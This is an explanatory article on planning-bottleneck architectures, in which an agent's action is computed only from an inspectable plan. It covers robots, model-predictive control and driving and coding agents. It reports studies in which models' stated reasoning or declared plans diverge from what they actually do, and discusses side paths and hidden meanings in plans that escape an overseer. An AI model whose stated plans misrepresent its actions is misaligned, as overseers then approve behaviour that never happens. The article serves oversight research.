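# Architectures that force every action through an inspectable planning bottleneck

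## What it means to force every action through a plan

An artificial agent with a planning bottleneck turns what it perceives into an explicit plan and computes its action from that plan alone. The plan may be a list of motor commands, a short program, a paragraph of text or a generated video, and a person or another program can inspect it before the agent acts. The idea draws on the mobile robots of the 1960s and the control of oil refineries in the 1970s. It matters again because many current agents run on large neural networks whose inner computations nobody can read directly, and a readable plan that really determined the action would get around part of that problem.

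The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic still define the term differently. An older definition from Wooldridge and Jennings, which Botti (2025) adopts in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, is enough here. It defines an agent as a computing system that sits in some environment and acts there flexibly and on its own to meet its design objectives. The agent perceives, decides, and acts in a repeating loop.

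Suppose a warehouse robot has to fetch a box from aisle C and bring it to the loading dock. Its *observation* is its sensor data at one moment, such as a camera image and some wheel readings. Its *action* is the command sent to the wheels and the gripper. A *policy* is a learned function that maps the observation and the order to be filled directly to an action, without search. A *plan* is an object that the robot produces before it moves, such as "drive to aisle C, stop at the third shelf, grip the box, drive to the dock", or the same trip written as four hundred pairs of wheel speeds. The *planner* produces the plan, and the *executor* turns it into motor commands.

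Many planners also need a *world model*, which takes the present situation and a candidate action and predicts the situation that should follow. An engineer could write one by hand using a floor map and the robot's coordinates, so that driving at half a metre per second for two seconds moves the robot one metre. A learned world model is trained on recordings instead, and it often represents the situation as a *latent state*, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The numbers are learned because they help prediction, and nobody chooses what each one represents.

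The term "executor" is often used more broadly than it is here. In *As Expected?* (2026), an executor computes its action as $a_t = \pi(q, o_t, c_t)$, where $q$ is the task, $o_t$ the current observation and $c_t$ a record of everything so far. An executor of this kind has unrestricted access to observations. A planning bottleneck differs from similar architectures in that its executor receives only the plan.

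### One robot, three wirings

The simplest robot uses what we will call a direct policy, $a = \pi(o)$, which maps the camera observation $o$ straight to a motor action $a$. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the ordinary vision-language-action model this way, as a neural network that takes in images and an instruction and outputs robot motion. The network may do something like planning internally, but it produces no plan that anyone can read.

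Now let the robot write its plan down before it moves, and leave the camera connected while it acts. Call this the displayed plan. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give the formula, with $z$ for the written text:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\;\pi(a \mid z, o)$$

The observation $o$ shapes the text and is used again when the network computes the action, so the action can contradict the text. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the robot's text correctly names the alphabet soup as the next thing to pick up, but its hand closes on the cream cheese. On tasks close to the training data, their robot's texts were 100% accurate, and most failures came from the part that generates motion. To address this, they sample several motions, predict where each would lead, and have a separate vision-language model select the one whose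 outcome fits the text. They report gains of up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that recombine learned skills, but the action still depends directly on the camera observation.

Software agents often have the same structure. In *Plan-and-Act* (2025), a planner breaks a web task into steps, and an executor uses each step and the current page's HTML to choose what to click. By design, the plan guides the executor but leaves it some flexibility.

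In the remaining design, the camera feeds only the planner, and the executor receives only the plan, so $a = f(z)$. Suppose an identical box sits in aisle B, on the way to aisle C. The displayed-plan robot might stop and take it, because the image of that box reaches the part that computes motion. The plan-only executor can't, because it never receives an image. Only this second wiring is a planning bottleneck. Its action depends on the plan *by construction*, a property that can be stated precisely in formal terms and that an engineer can check by tracing which components feed which. A *side path* is any route by which information reaches the action without passing through the inspected plan, such as the displayed-plan robot's camera feed, which carries a lot of information.

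Foutter and colleagues define a stricter version, in which each stage of the written reasoning depends only on the stage before it and the action depends only on the last stage. They treat this as an ideal and train a driving model to approximate it more closely, though the model still receives camera input. A planning bottleneck requires only that the plan be the sole input to the step that produces the action, so the planner can use the camera in any way.

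The plan-only robot's observations affect its actions only through the next plan, so it can't react to anything new between plans. If a pallet rolls into the aisle just after planning ends, the robot will hit it unless a new plan arrives in time or a separate safety device stops the wheels. Designers therefore make the robot plan often, or they let the executor read a few sensors directly, such as the wheel sensors it needs to hold a commanded speed. How much this direct access weakens the bottleneck depends on how much information the executor can get through it.

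### Why an overseer would want this

An overseer of the direct policy can only watch the robot and react. With a plan, a person or a program can check the route before the robot moves and reject it if it goes through an aisle where people are working. This assumes that the robot will then follow the plan, and the evidence on whether systems follow the plans they display is not encouraging.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had language-model agents declare a plan and then passed it to a generic executor, which reasons a little, takes one step, reads the result and repeats. A rule-based checker counted the runs in which the declared steps occurred in the declared order. The checker was fairly lenient, since it allowed extra actions between steps. Across four benchmarks and three models, between 12% and 68% of runs kept to the declared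 structure. Agents kept to long plans least often. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, the model Qwen3.6 kept to 59% of its plans of four or five steps and to about 5% of those with more than ten. A person who had approved one of those long plans would usually have approved a sequence that never took place. Some of the misses may be due to the matching rules, and leaving a plan can be sensible when a page turns out differently than expected, but the person still has not approved what the agent did instead.

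Oota and colleagues also built executors whose control flow depends on the kind of plan declared, which guarantees the order of steps by construction. This resembles a planning bottleneck but is weaker, because the language model that carries out each step still reads the environment.

Displayed plans do influence what an agent does. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of the programming agent SWE-agent, with four language models and eight variations of the plan. Giving the agent the standard plan improved its results, periodic reminders of the plan could reduce violations, and a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. But the plan is only one influence among several, including workflows the model learned in training, and the text of the plan doesn't show which influence determined a given action.

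An overseer has reason to doubt the next plan even if a thousand earlier plans matched their actions. Foutter and colleagues point out that a policy whose actions came only through its written reasoning would always look consistent to a perfect judge, but a policy can also write perfectly consistent reasoning while computing the action along a path that bypasses it. In the warehouse, the network might pick a box from the image and separately compose a plan that fits. On ordinary days the plan and the action agree because both come from the same image. The track record therefore gives the overseer little evidence about whether they will agree on the unusual days that matter most for oversight.

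In a comparison on 200 driving scenes, a model from the Alpamayo family frequently produced better trajectories after reinforcement learning, even where its written reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. With only 200 scenes and human judgements of the text, this evidence is suggestive at most, and the paper reporting it calls the coupling between text and driving inconclusive. This uncertainty is already a problem for anyone who wants to rely on the text. A planning bottleneck removes the need to establish this coupling by observation, at least for the step from plan to action.

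### From Shakey to learned world models

Early robots were much closer to the plan-only design than most current ones. The standard example is Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. The later version of its software used statements of formal logic to describe facts such as the robot's coordinates, whether a door was open, and which room a box was in (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017, *Shakey*). A planner called STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions that would lead from the current statements to the desired ones. A person could read both the world model and the plan.

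Researchers call such agents deliberative. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) reduces the reasoning part of a deliberative agent to a planner and a world model, working in a cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) used the same four words for the framework he was attacking. He observed that in Shakey and its contemporaries, the planner "could ignore the actual world, and operate in the model".

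Strictly speaking, even Shakey had side paths that let the executor look at the world. An execution program named PLANEX monitored the plan's progress in the real world and replanned when something went wrong. Below it, the routine for going through a door was a table of conditions and responses, and one row had the robot take a picture if it didn't know whether the door was open. Peter Hart, who worked on the project, calls this ability to detect and recover from errors critically important, because things often go wrong when a physical robot carries out its plans.

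Brooks's harsher complaint was that the robots were too slow. They ran in mostly static rooms prepared for them, on the most powerful computers available, and still moved excruciatingly slowly. They spent most of their time on perception and building the model, and relatively little on planning. From about 1984, he and others built reactive robots, which respond directly to their sensors. In the terms used above, these are direct policies written by hand. Brooks argued that a complete internal model of the world is impossible to obtain and that competent action doesn't need one. According to Botti, hybrids had become normal for complex robots by the 1990s, with a planning layer on top and a reactive layer below that could override the plan in an emergency. Designers added this side path deliberately and for good reasons.

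Control engineers developed something similar. In model-predictive control (MPC), a computer uses an explicit model of a plant to calculate the sequence of adjustments with the best predicted result, makes only the first adjustment, measures the plant again and repeats the calculation. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, find the idea in publications of 1963 and 1967, and date the first application at Shell Oil to 1973. Process units earn most when they run close to their limits, and MPC can include those limits in the calculation and so predict violations.

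The model in one of the earliest versions, which Richalet and colleagues presented in 1976, was just a weighted sum:

$$y_{k+j} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\, u_{k+j-i}$$

Here $y$ is a measured output such as a temperature, $u$ is an input such as a flow rate, and $h_i$ is how strongly an input affects the output $i$ steps later. Engineers obtained these weights from tests on the running plant. The result was a very simple learned world model in which every number had a plain meaning.

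If a neural network trained on video or sensor logs replaces the weighted sum, the same loop can in principle steer a robot in surroundings that nobody knows how to describe in equations or logic. This answers one of the two classic objections to deliberative agents that Lassiter and Bent repeat from Wooldridge and Jennings, that translating the real world into symbols accurately and in time is too hard. The other objection is that processes in the world are hard to represent, and hard to reason about even once represented. However, the predictions now concern a latent state, whose numbers have no labels. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has nonetheless described agents that act by optimising against such a model as safe by design.

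### Two families, and what to ask of them

Today's planning bottlenecks come in two families, which are hard to oversee for different reasons. In the first, an optimiser finds the actions. The warehouse robot tries hundreds of wheel-speed sequences in its world model, perhaps using a sampling search called the cross-entropy method, and sends the start of the sequence with the best predicted outcome to the executor. The executor has almost nothing left to do, so it has little room to depart from the plan. But the plan is a list of wheel speeds, so the overseer has to consult the world model, and trust it, to learn where they lead.

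In the other family, a generator writes a plan as a program, text or video, and the executor decodes the actions from it. A plan like "Grip the box" is easy to read, but it leaves the angle of approach and the force of the grip to the executor. If the executor needs the camera to work those out, camera input can again affect the actions without passing through the plan.

The wiring of an architecture that forces every action through a plan can guarantee a link between the plan and the action, but not that the plan's contents are sound. A robot can follow its plan exactly while its world model is wrong about the floor, or while the plan's wording makes the executor do something the reader did not expect. A robot that must finish planning before it moves also acts more slowly, and one that can't check its surroundings between plans will sometimes drop the box.

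## What the wiring guarantees and what a test can show

The guarantee of a planning bottleneck fits into one line of probability theory. Let $o$ be the current observation, such as the warehouse robot's camera image. Let $h$ be the agent's memory, which may hold earlier images, earlier plans and the order it has to fill. The planner computes a plan $p = f(o, h)$, and the executor computes an action $a = g(p)$. Both functions may be large neural networks that nobody can read. It still follows that

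$$P(a \mid p, o, h) = P(a \mid p)$$

The left side is the probability of an action given the plan, the image and the entire memory, and the right side is its probability given the plan alone. The two are always equal, so once the plan is known, the image and the memory give no further information about the action. In statistical terms, $a$ is conditionally independent of $o$ and $h$ given $p$. The executor may add randomness, such as jitter in a motor, as long as it is independent of the image and the memory.

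The equation holds for every image, including those the robot has never been shown. Someone could put a second box in aisle B, dim the lights, or hold up a sign with a secret instruction on it. If the planner still produces the same plan, the executor sends the wheels the same commands.

Information theory adds a limit on how much the surroundings can influence the action. Its unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The entropy $H(p)$ is roughly the average number of such questions that somebody would need to identify the plan, and it can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible plans. The mutual information $I(x;y)$ is the number of bits that knowing $x$ saves somebody who wants to identify $y$. In a planning bottleneck,

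$$I(o,h;a) \;\le\; I(o,h;p) \;\le\; H(p)$$

The inequality on the left is the data-processing inequality. In words, processing a message can't add information about where the message came from. If a clerk summarises a letter and a colleague acts on the summary alone, nobody can learn more about the letter from the colleague's actions than from the summary. The proof is short. There are two ways of adding up what the plan and the action together reveal about the image and the memory:

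$$I(o,h;p) + I(o,h;a \mid p) \;=\; I(o,h;a) + I(o,h;p \mid a)$$

The term $I(o,h;a \mid p)$ is the information the action gives about $o$ and $h$ to someone who already has the plan, and the wiring makes it zero. The last term can't be negative, so $I(o,h;a)$ is at most $I(o,h;p)$. The inequality on the right holds because $o$ and $h$ can't give more information about the plan than the plan's entropy.

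### What an engineer has to check

All of this depends on the wiring diagram being accurate, and on an overseer reading the right object at the right time.

1. The executor receives nothing but the plan. This is harder to check when the planner and the executor are parts of one neural network. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, keeps a cache of intermediate results for everything it has read. The part that generates motion may read the cached results for the camera image as well as the text of the plan.
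2. No state passes from one step to the next outside the plan. An executor that remembers earlier plans may carry out "drive to aisle C" differently after a plan that asked for top speed. Its actions still depend on plans alone, but the overseer then needs the whole sequence of plans to predict them. An executor that remembers sensor readings has a side path.
3. The object that the overseer inspects is the object that the executor runs. A summary, a translation or a rounded copy doesn't count.
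4. Inspection comes before execution. The equations hold without this, but an overseer who reads the plan afterwards can't stop anything.

If the robot starts moving as soon as planning ends, its start time depends on how long the planner took, which in turn depends on the image. Sending plans at fixed times removes this dependence.

With one extra connection to the executor, the plan is no longer guaranteed to determine the action. Suppose a designer wants the robot to react to people and feeds the executor a single bit $s$ from the camera, so that $a = g(p, s)$. Nothing in the diagram then prevents the executor from following the plan when $s = 0$ and driving somewhere else when $s = 1$. This is possible even though the limit rises only from $H(p)$ to $H(p) + H(s)$, an increase of at most one bit. If the executor receives the whole camera image, it could ignore the plan entirely, and the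 limit also becomes useless because a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels can hold about 7.4 million bits.

A designer can keep most of the guarantee by restricting what the extra input can do. If that input can only cut power to the wheels, every action is either the planned one or a stop, and an overseer can allow for both.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The wiring excludes other routes to the action, but it doesn't guarantee that the plan has any effect. An executor that drives straight ahead regardless of the plan still satisfies the equation.

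It also does not show that every part of the plan affects what the executor does. If the plan is "drive slowly to aisle C, because the floor is wet", an executor that only looks for the letter of the aisle will ignore both the speed and the reason, but a person reading the plan would believe that the robot will be careful.

The words may also have acquired another meaning. If designers train the planner and the executor together to deliver as many boxes as possible, the two networks can end up using any code that works, and "slowly" might come to select the left-hand corridor. Researchers have measured this kind of hidden content, called leakage, in other models. The problem is smaller if the executor is an ordinary interpreter for a published language, because anyone can look up what each word makes it do. With a learned executor, only experiments can show what effect each part of a plan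 has.

The limit $H(p)$ can be much larger than the amount of information an overseer uses. Suppose a plan consists of 25 actions, each with a 16-bit speed for the left wheel and another for the right. The plan then takes $25 \times 2 \times 16 = 800$ bits. If an overseer looks at the plotted route and sorts it into one of 1,000 kinds, such as "to aisle C by the north corridor", the overseer uses only about 10 of those bits, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Up to 790 more bits can reach the motors without affecting the overseer's judgement, even though all of them were on the screen.

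Most of that remainder is probably harmless, such as tiny differences in speed, but the calculation doesn't distinguish harmless bits from the rest. It also gives only an upper bound. A planner that in practice produces 250 different plans has an entropy of at most about 8 bits, however many numbers each plan contains. And a program can use more of the plan than a person can, for instance by checking all 50 speeds against a limit.

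The 800-bit limit is about one nine-thousandth the size of a camera image, so the bottleneck does restrict what can get through. A short text plan has a similar limit, since fifty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 780 bits. A designer can lower the limit by using coarser speeds or fewer words, but this makes the plan less precise. The limit applies to each plan, so an agent that replans after each step can pass that many bits at every step.

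### Ten driving models and what they said they would do

Most driving models that write out their reasoning have only a displayed plan, so determining whether the text is related to the driving requires experiments.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, compared what ten models wrote with the paths they then produced. The team used KITScenes LongTail, a collection of 1,000 nine-second scenes that they recorded on German roads and selected for being unusual, with road closures, accidents, construction sites and bad weather. Ordinary scenes would have revealed little, because almost any text agrees with almost any path on an empty straight road.

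Each model wrote its reasoning and then gave a path for the next five seconds. A small classifier extracted four intended actions from the text: steering and acceleration for the first three seconds, and the same for the last two. Simple rules converted the path into the corresponding actions. At least one of the four differed between the text and the path in 50 to 97% of scenes, depending on the model. The mismatch persisted when three general-purpose models reasoned in Spanish or Chinese.

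That criterion is strict because all four actions must match. Individually, the stated actions matched the path 50 to 77% of the time. If a model got each action right 77% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all four right in only about 35% of scenes. The classifier may also misread some texts. It scored about 0.95 out of 1 on reworded action phrases in three languages, but short phrases are easier to classify than passages of real reasoning. Even so, a match rate of 50 to 77% is far too low to predict what the car will do from its text.

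Wagner and colleagues then rewired the models into something close to a planning bottleneck. They ran the stated actions through a kinematic model, a set of equations that treats the car as a bicycle with a known wheelbase and a maximum steering angle. The camera images no longer reach the step that computes the path. But the kinematic model uses one set of parameters below 60 km/h and another above, so the car's speed remains a small input that bypasses the stated actions.

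The driving score in the table runs from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like the human expert, with 7 for the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed and 4 for a reasonable path that ignores the instruction. The last column leaves out ties.

| Model | Scenes where all stated actions match the path (%) | Score of the model's own path | Score of the stated actions, run through the kinematic model | Comparisons won by the stated actions (%) |
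|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 28.6 | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86.0 |
| OneVL | 39.1 | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80.0 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 15.9 | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46.2 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0 | 5.06 | 4.69 | 37.9 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50.3 | 3.65 | 4.01 | 75.8 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 43.5 | 4.40 | 4.55 | 67.9 |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.7 | 2.15 | 3.49 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.9 | 4.05 | 4.10 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33.4 | 4.18 | 4.31 | 67.6 |
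| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.7 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85.1 |

Eight of the ten models drove better when the equations carried out their stated actions. The improvement is clear for six of them, but for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash it is no larger than the variation between runs. The models that drove worst gained the most. Molmo2-ER often copied the car's past path into its answer. The evaluation replaced these copies with a path at constant speed and heading, so part of Molmo2-ER's large gain is probably a gain over that default path.

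Wagner and colleagues describe the typical model as a good planner held back by a bad decoder. Nvidia's two Alpamayo models are the exception. They drove best, but they acted on their text in only about one scene in seven and drove worse when forced to act on it.

The rewiring raised the match between stated actions and path to between 0.88 and 1.00. The match can fall below 1 even in a design meant to enforce agreement, because the wiring ensures only that the commands determine the path. A classifier may still label the resulting curve as a different action from the one stated in the sentence it came from.

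The command vocabulary itself also limits driving quality. When Wagner and colleagues reduced the human expert's driving to the same few commands and ran those through the kinematic model, the result scored 5.93, whereas the expert's recorded path would score 10. Even if each of the four commands had sixteen options, a whole plan would carry at most 16 bits. A reader can take in all of that, but it omits much of what makes driving good. This restriction could hurt the performance of a strong driver like Alpamayo 2 more than that of a weak one.

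All these scores come from comparing paths with reference paths, with other traffic not reacting. In a simulator where traffic does react, their correlation with the simulator's own driving score was 0.59, so they are only a reasonable stand-in for it.

### Removing the text and changing it

Wagner and colleagues also removed the text in four of the models, by hiding it from the path decoder in the Alpamayo models and cutting off the reasoning in AutoVLA and OneVL. Scores changed by between −0.06 and +0.16 points, and three of the four models did very slightly better. They then increased the randomness of the Alpamayo models' text until it was nonsense. The match between text and path fell much further than the driving score. The path decoder can probably bypass the text by using the transformer's cache, which still holds the results for the camera images.

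OneVL fails the requirement that the inspected object be the one the system executes. It computes its path from latent reasoning tokens, which are vectors. A separate decoder turns these vectors into sentences for the reader, so editing the sentences could not change the path.

Deleting a text and reversing its message are different tests, and they can give opposite answers. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did both with four models on up to 799 scenes. They took the model's own text, changed "nudge left" to "nudge right" or made a similar edit, left the scene alone, and let the model compute a new path. A network may react to any change of wording, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

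$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{self}})$$

Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path that follows the unedited text, $a_T$ is the path after edit $T$, and $D$ is the average distance in metres between the two paths. For scale, the test also measured how far blanking the cameras moved the path.

AutoVLA and another model, ORION, reacted mainly to whether there was any text. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler had about 16% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while edits that changed the decision had about 3%. In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, deleting the text moved the path by half a centimetre on average, while rewriting the decision moved it by 64 centimetres, and by about two metres at the far end. The three kinds of decision edit had 14 to 19% of the effect of blanking its cameras.

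AutoVLA's text predicts its driving better than Alpamayo 1.5's does, even though Alpamayo is the model that reacts to the content of its text. When AutoVLA's unedited text stated a direction, the car went that way in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo's car did so in 71 of 155, no better than chance. AutoVLA's text and path probably agree because both come from the same inputs. In Alpamayo, the text influences the path somewhat, but other inputs seem to decide most of where it goes. The measure may be unfair to Alpamayo because it is based only on which side the path ends on, so a small move to the left on a road that bends right would count as a contradiction. Still, an overseer normally has only texts and paths to compare, and that comparison would have ranked AutoVLA as the model whose text can be relied on.

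These results partly conflict with those of Wagner and colleagues, who found that the paths of Alpamayo 1.5 depend only weakly on its text. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each group measured. A path can move by half a metre without changing the driving score. A model may also be unaffected by nonsense text yet follow a fluent but wrong instruction. Similarly, removing AutoVLA's text changed its path but hardly affected how well it drove.

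In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory rationales on a single scene, and its path didn't change at all. An average shift of half a metre over 349 recorded events could still include many scenes where the path stays the same.

Their main study compares 13 models on questions about cause and effect in traffic, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. Answer accuracy was practically uncorrelated with the error of the predicted paths ($r = -0.1$), but thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction. A comparison between models also can't show whether the text influences the path within any one model, so this finding is only indirectly relevant here.

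Training a model on written reasoning doesn't make its actions depend on that reasoning either, at least on ordinary roads. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained versions of the same model with different inputs removed. With camera images, the model scored 92.6 out of 100 on predicting three seconds of driving, both with and without reasoning. With neither images nor reasoning, it scored 92.9. When they replaced the decision in the text with an incompatible one from another scene, the score was 92.4. When they withheld the car's speed, recent positions and route, the score fell to 54.6. In a simulation where the model's own path moved the car, withholding the same information lowered the score from 92.4 to 79.2.

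So a side path of a few numbers was enough to determine most of the driving. In one test, Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent movement. In every case they inspected, the model gave correct reasons for turning one way and then turned the other. A blindfolded model scores 92.9 on the benchmark, so the benchmark doesn't require much reasoning, and its results support only limited conclusions about difficult scenes. But the dependence on text was also weak on KITScenes LongTail, where the scenes are difficult.

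Experiments of this kind can only sample, since each run tries one edit in one scene. Even if all 400 scenes in the test portion of KITScenes LongTail had shown perfect agreement, by a standard statistical rule the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 0.75%, or one scene in 130. That figure also applies only to scenes like those in the sample. A network that ignored its text in one rare situation would very likely pass. The conditional-independence statement does not have this limitation, because it rests on a missing connection.

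A planning bottleneck still needs tests, because its wiring doesn't determine which parts of a plan have an effect. But these tests are simpler because the surroundings can't change the result, so a tester can run the executor by itself on edited plans, without cameras or streets.

### Agents that write software and browse the web

Software agents usually have a displayed plan too. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues varied a plan that gave agents fixed instructions for repairing a program: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch. They scored each run from 0 to 1 by whether the agent took all the steps, whether it took them in the right order, and whether it added others. Even with a reminder of the plan every five steps, average scores ranged from 0.42 for the failed runs of the model DeepSeek-R1 to 0.92 for the successful runs of Devstral-small.

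As with the driving models, how closely an agent follows a plan is a poor guide to how much the plan affects it. DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan least, yet its results fell most when Liu and colleagues removed the plan. Devstral-small followed the plan closely, but its results fell only slightly without it because training had already taught it a similar routine. When Liu and colleagues told Devstral-small to patch the code before reproducing the bug, it usually still reproduced the bug first.

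Some effects of editing the plan had nothing to do with its meaning. After Liu and colleagues deleted the line about reproducing the bug, DeepSeek-R1 began to write malformed commands in 349 of 497 tasks, and many of those runs stopped early. The edit had disturbed the model's ability to use its tools, but an overseer who knew only that the plan had changed and the results had got worse might conclude that the missing step was important.

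Oota and colleagues found less benefit from plans on the same collection of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified. When a model wrote its own plan and a generic executor received it as text, the success rate fell from 38% to 36% with DeepSeek-V4, rose from 18% to 22% with Qwen3.6, and hardly changed with Gemma 4. The results may differ because the two studies used different models, and because the other study tested a routine that people had worked out in advance, while this one tested plans that the model wrote for each task.

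Their figures for how often agents keep to a declared plan also need some caution. Two people judged 100 runs on simulated household tasks, and their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic checker's agreement with each of them was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34. If two careful readers often disagree about whether an agent followed its plan, a more precise percentage won't resolve that disagreement.

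The executors that Oota and colleagues built to enforce the order of steps avoid part of this problem, since nobody has to judge the order afterwards. But the agent may still not finish the plan. On the household tasks, agents with a limited number of moves finished every step of a fixed plan in 54 to 73% of cases, depending on the model. With larger plans, which split the task into subtasks, they finished every step in 30 to 41%.

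## Actions computed by a model-predictive optimiser

When a robot computes its actions by model-predictive control (MPC), an overseer can record the planned motor commands and the prediction that led the planner to select them. How informative these records are depends on how often the robot replans and on whether the search finds the actions itself or chooses among suggestions from a learned policy.

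### One control step

Many recent planners of this type use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a kind of world model that predicts latent states without generating images. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual control loop. For the warehouse robot, one step of this loop would go as follows.

1. An encoder network turns the camera image into a latent state. The same encoder turns a picture of the goal, such as the box standing on the loading dock, into a second latent state.
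2. The planner samples a set of candidate action sequences, each $H$ actions long.
3. A predictor network computes the latent state that should follow the first action of a candidate. It then takes that prediction and the second action as its input, and continues to the end of the sequence.
4. The planner gives each candidate a cost, which is the distance between its final predicted state and the goal state.
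5. The planner samples new candidates near the cheapest ones and scores them too, usually for a fixed number of rounds.
6. The robot executes the first action of the winning sequence, or a first block of several actions. Then it takes a new picture and starts again.

With $E$ for the encoder, $f$ for the predictor and $o$ for the camera image, the planner is looking for

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \lVert \hat z_H - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2, \qquad \hat z_0 = E(o), \quad \hat z_{k+1} = f(\hat z_k, a_k)$$

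*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses planners with this objective. The double bars mean that the planner squares the difference between each number in the predicted state and its counterpart in the goal state, then adds up the squares. The planner scores only the final state, whereas Wang and colleagues add up weighted distances after every action. This difference matters when the robot replans.

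No planner can try every sequence, since a plan of 25 pairs of 16-bit wheel speeds has $2^{800}$ possible values. The cross-entropy method (CEM) narrows the search in rounds. An example with one number per plan can be worked by hand. Suppose the robot stands at position 0 on a straight track, with the goal 3 metres ahead. A plan is one speed $a$, which the robot holds for two seconds. The latent state is the position, and the world model predicts $\hat z = 2a$. The planner samples five speeds.

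| Speed (m/s) | Predicted final position (m) | Cost (squared distance to the goal) | Weight under MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −2.0 | 25.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.76 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.96 | 0.117 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.36 | 0.578 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.305 |

CEM keeps the few candidates that score best, called the elites. If it keeps two, they are 1.2 and 2.0. The next round samples from a bell curve with their mean, 1.6, and their standard deviation, 0.4. If it draws 1.1, 1.4, 1.55, 1.7 and 2.2, the new elites are 1.4 and 1.55, and the curve narrows to a standard deviation of 0.075 around a mean of 1.475, close to the right answer of 1.5.

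Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) keeps every candidate. It weights each one in proportion to $e^{-\text{cost}/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights favour low-cost candidates, and takes the weighted average. With $\lambda = 1$, the weights in the last column give a speed of 1.40 m/s.

That speed wasn't among the five candidates, so the planner never scored it. This is harmless on a straight track, where the model would predict a final position of 2.79 metres. But if half of the good candidates pass a shelf on the left and half pass it on the right, their average may lead into the shelf. An overseer of an MPPI planner should therefore run the averaged sequence through the world model before trusting the recorded costs.

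Real plans have many more numbers. Hegde, Popov and colleagues at Nvidia tested planners on simulated robot arms in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026). On most of their tasks, a plan has five blocks of 35 numbers each. For every decision, CEM samples three rounds of 64 candidate plans and refits its distribution to the best eight in each round.

### What an inspector can read

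One such decision produces 192 candidate plans and 960 predicted latent states, each with 384 numbers. A person can learn much more from some of these records than from others.

The candidates are the easiest to use because they are motor commands, which an engineer can plot or check against limits on speed and force. They also show which alternatives the planner considered, something a written plan rarely includes. If none of the 192 candidates involves slowing down near the crossing, the planner never compared slowing down with driving on.

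The costs show how the planner ranked the candidates but not why one plan had a lower cost than another, because a single distance combines everything the latent state represents, including the position of the box, the posture of the arm and perhaps the lighting.

The predicted states would explain the costs, but they consist of unlabelled numbers. Researchers can train a separate decoder network to turn them into pictures, but the pictures can be inaccurate. When Wang and colleagues gave their model a red block, a colour absent from its training data, the decoder often drew a grey one, and it drew unfamiliar shapes as similar familiar ones. Hegde and colleagues put moving distractor objects into their scenes, and these were almost completely missing from the decoded predictions for one task. Omitting them is useful for planning, since they had no effect on the task, but it means that an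 overseer can't conclude much from a decoded picture that shows nobody standing in the way.

The chosen sequence allows the most rigorous check. With the images, network weights and random seeds, a program can repeat the calculation and confirm that the planner applied its selection rule. If the rule is to minimise predicted cost, the program can confirm that no scored candidate had a lower predicted cost than the chosen one. This is much stronger evidence about the origin of an action than a language model's written reasoning. However, it doesn't show that the predictions are accurate, and the search can favour exactly those plans for which they are wrong.

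### Only the first block is binding

Designers make robots replan because predictions get worse with distance. Cui and colleagues prove a bound on the *regret* of a plan, by which they mean how much less likely it is to reach the goal than the best possible sequence:

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 2\,T\,c\,\sqrt{R}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $R$ measures the world model's training error and $c$ depends on the data. The bound grows in proportion to the length of the plan. It holds for a modified training objective and a world in which each action has only one possible result. The actual regret may be smaller than the bound, but the bound fits the common experience that small errors accumulate.

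Replanning limits the errors, but it also means that the robot may not carry out most of the plan an overseer approved. Suppose a plan covers 25 actions and the robot executes five before it plans again. The overseer has seen all 25, but only the first five are certain to happen. The other 20 helped determine the choice of the first five, but the next plan may not continue them. The route may change because a new image justifies it, or merely because the search draws new random candidates and two corridors have nearly the same cost.

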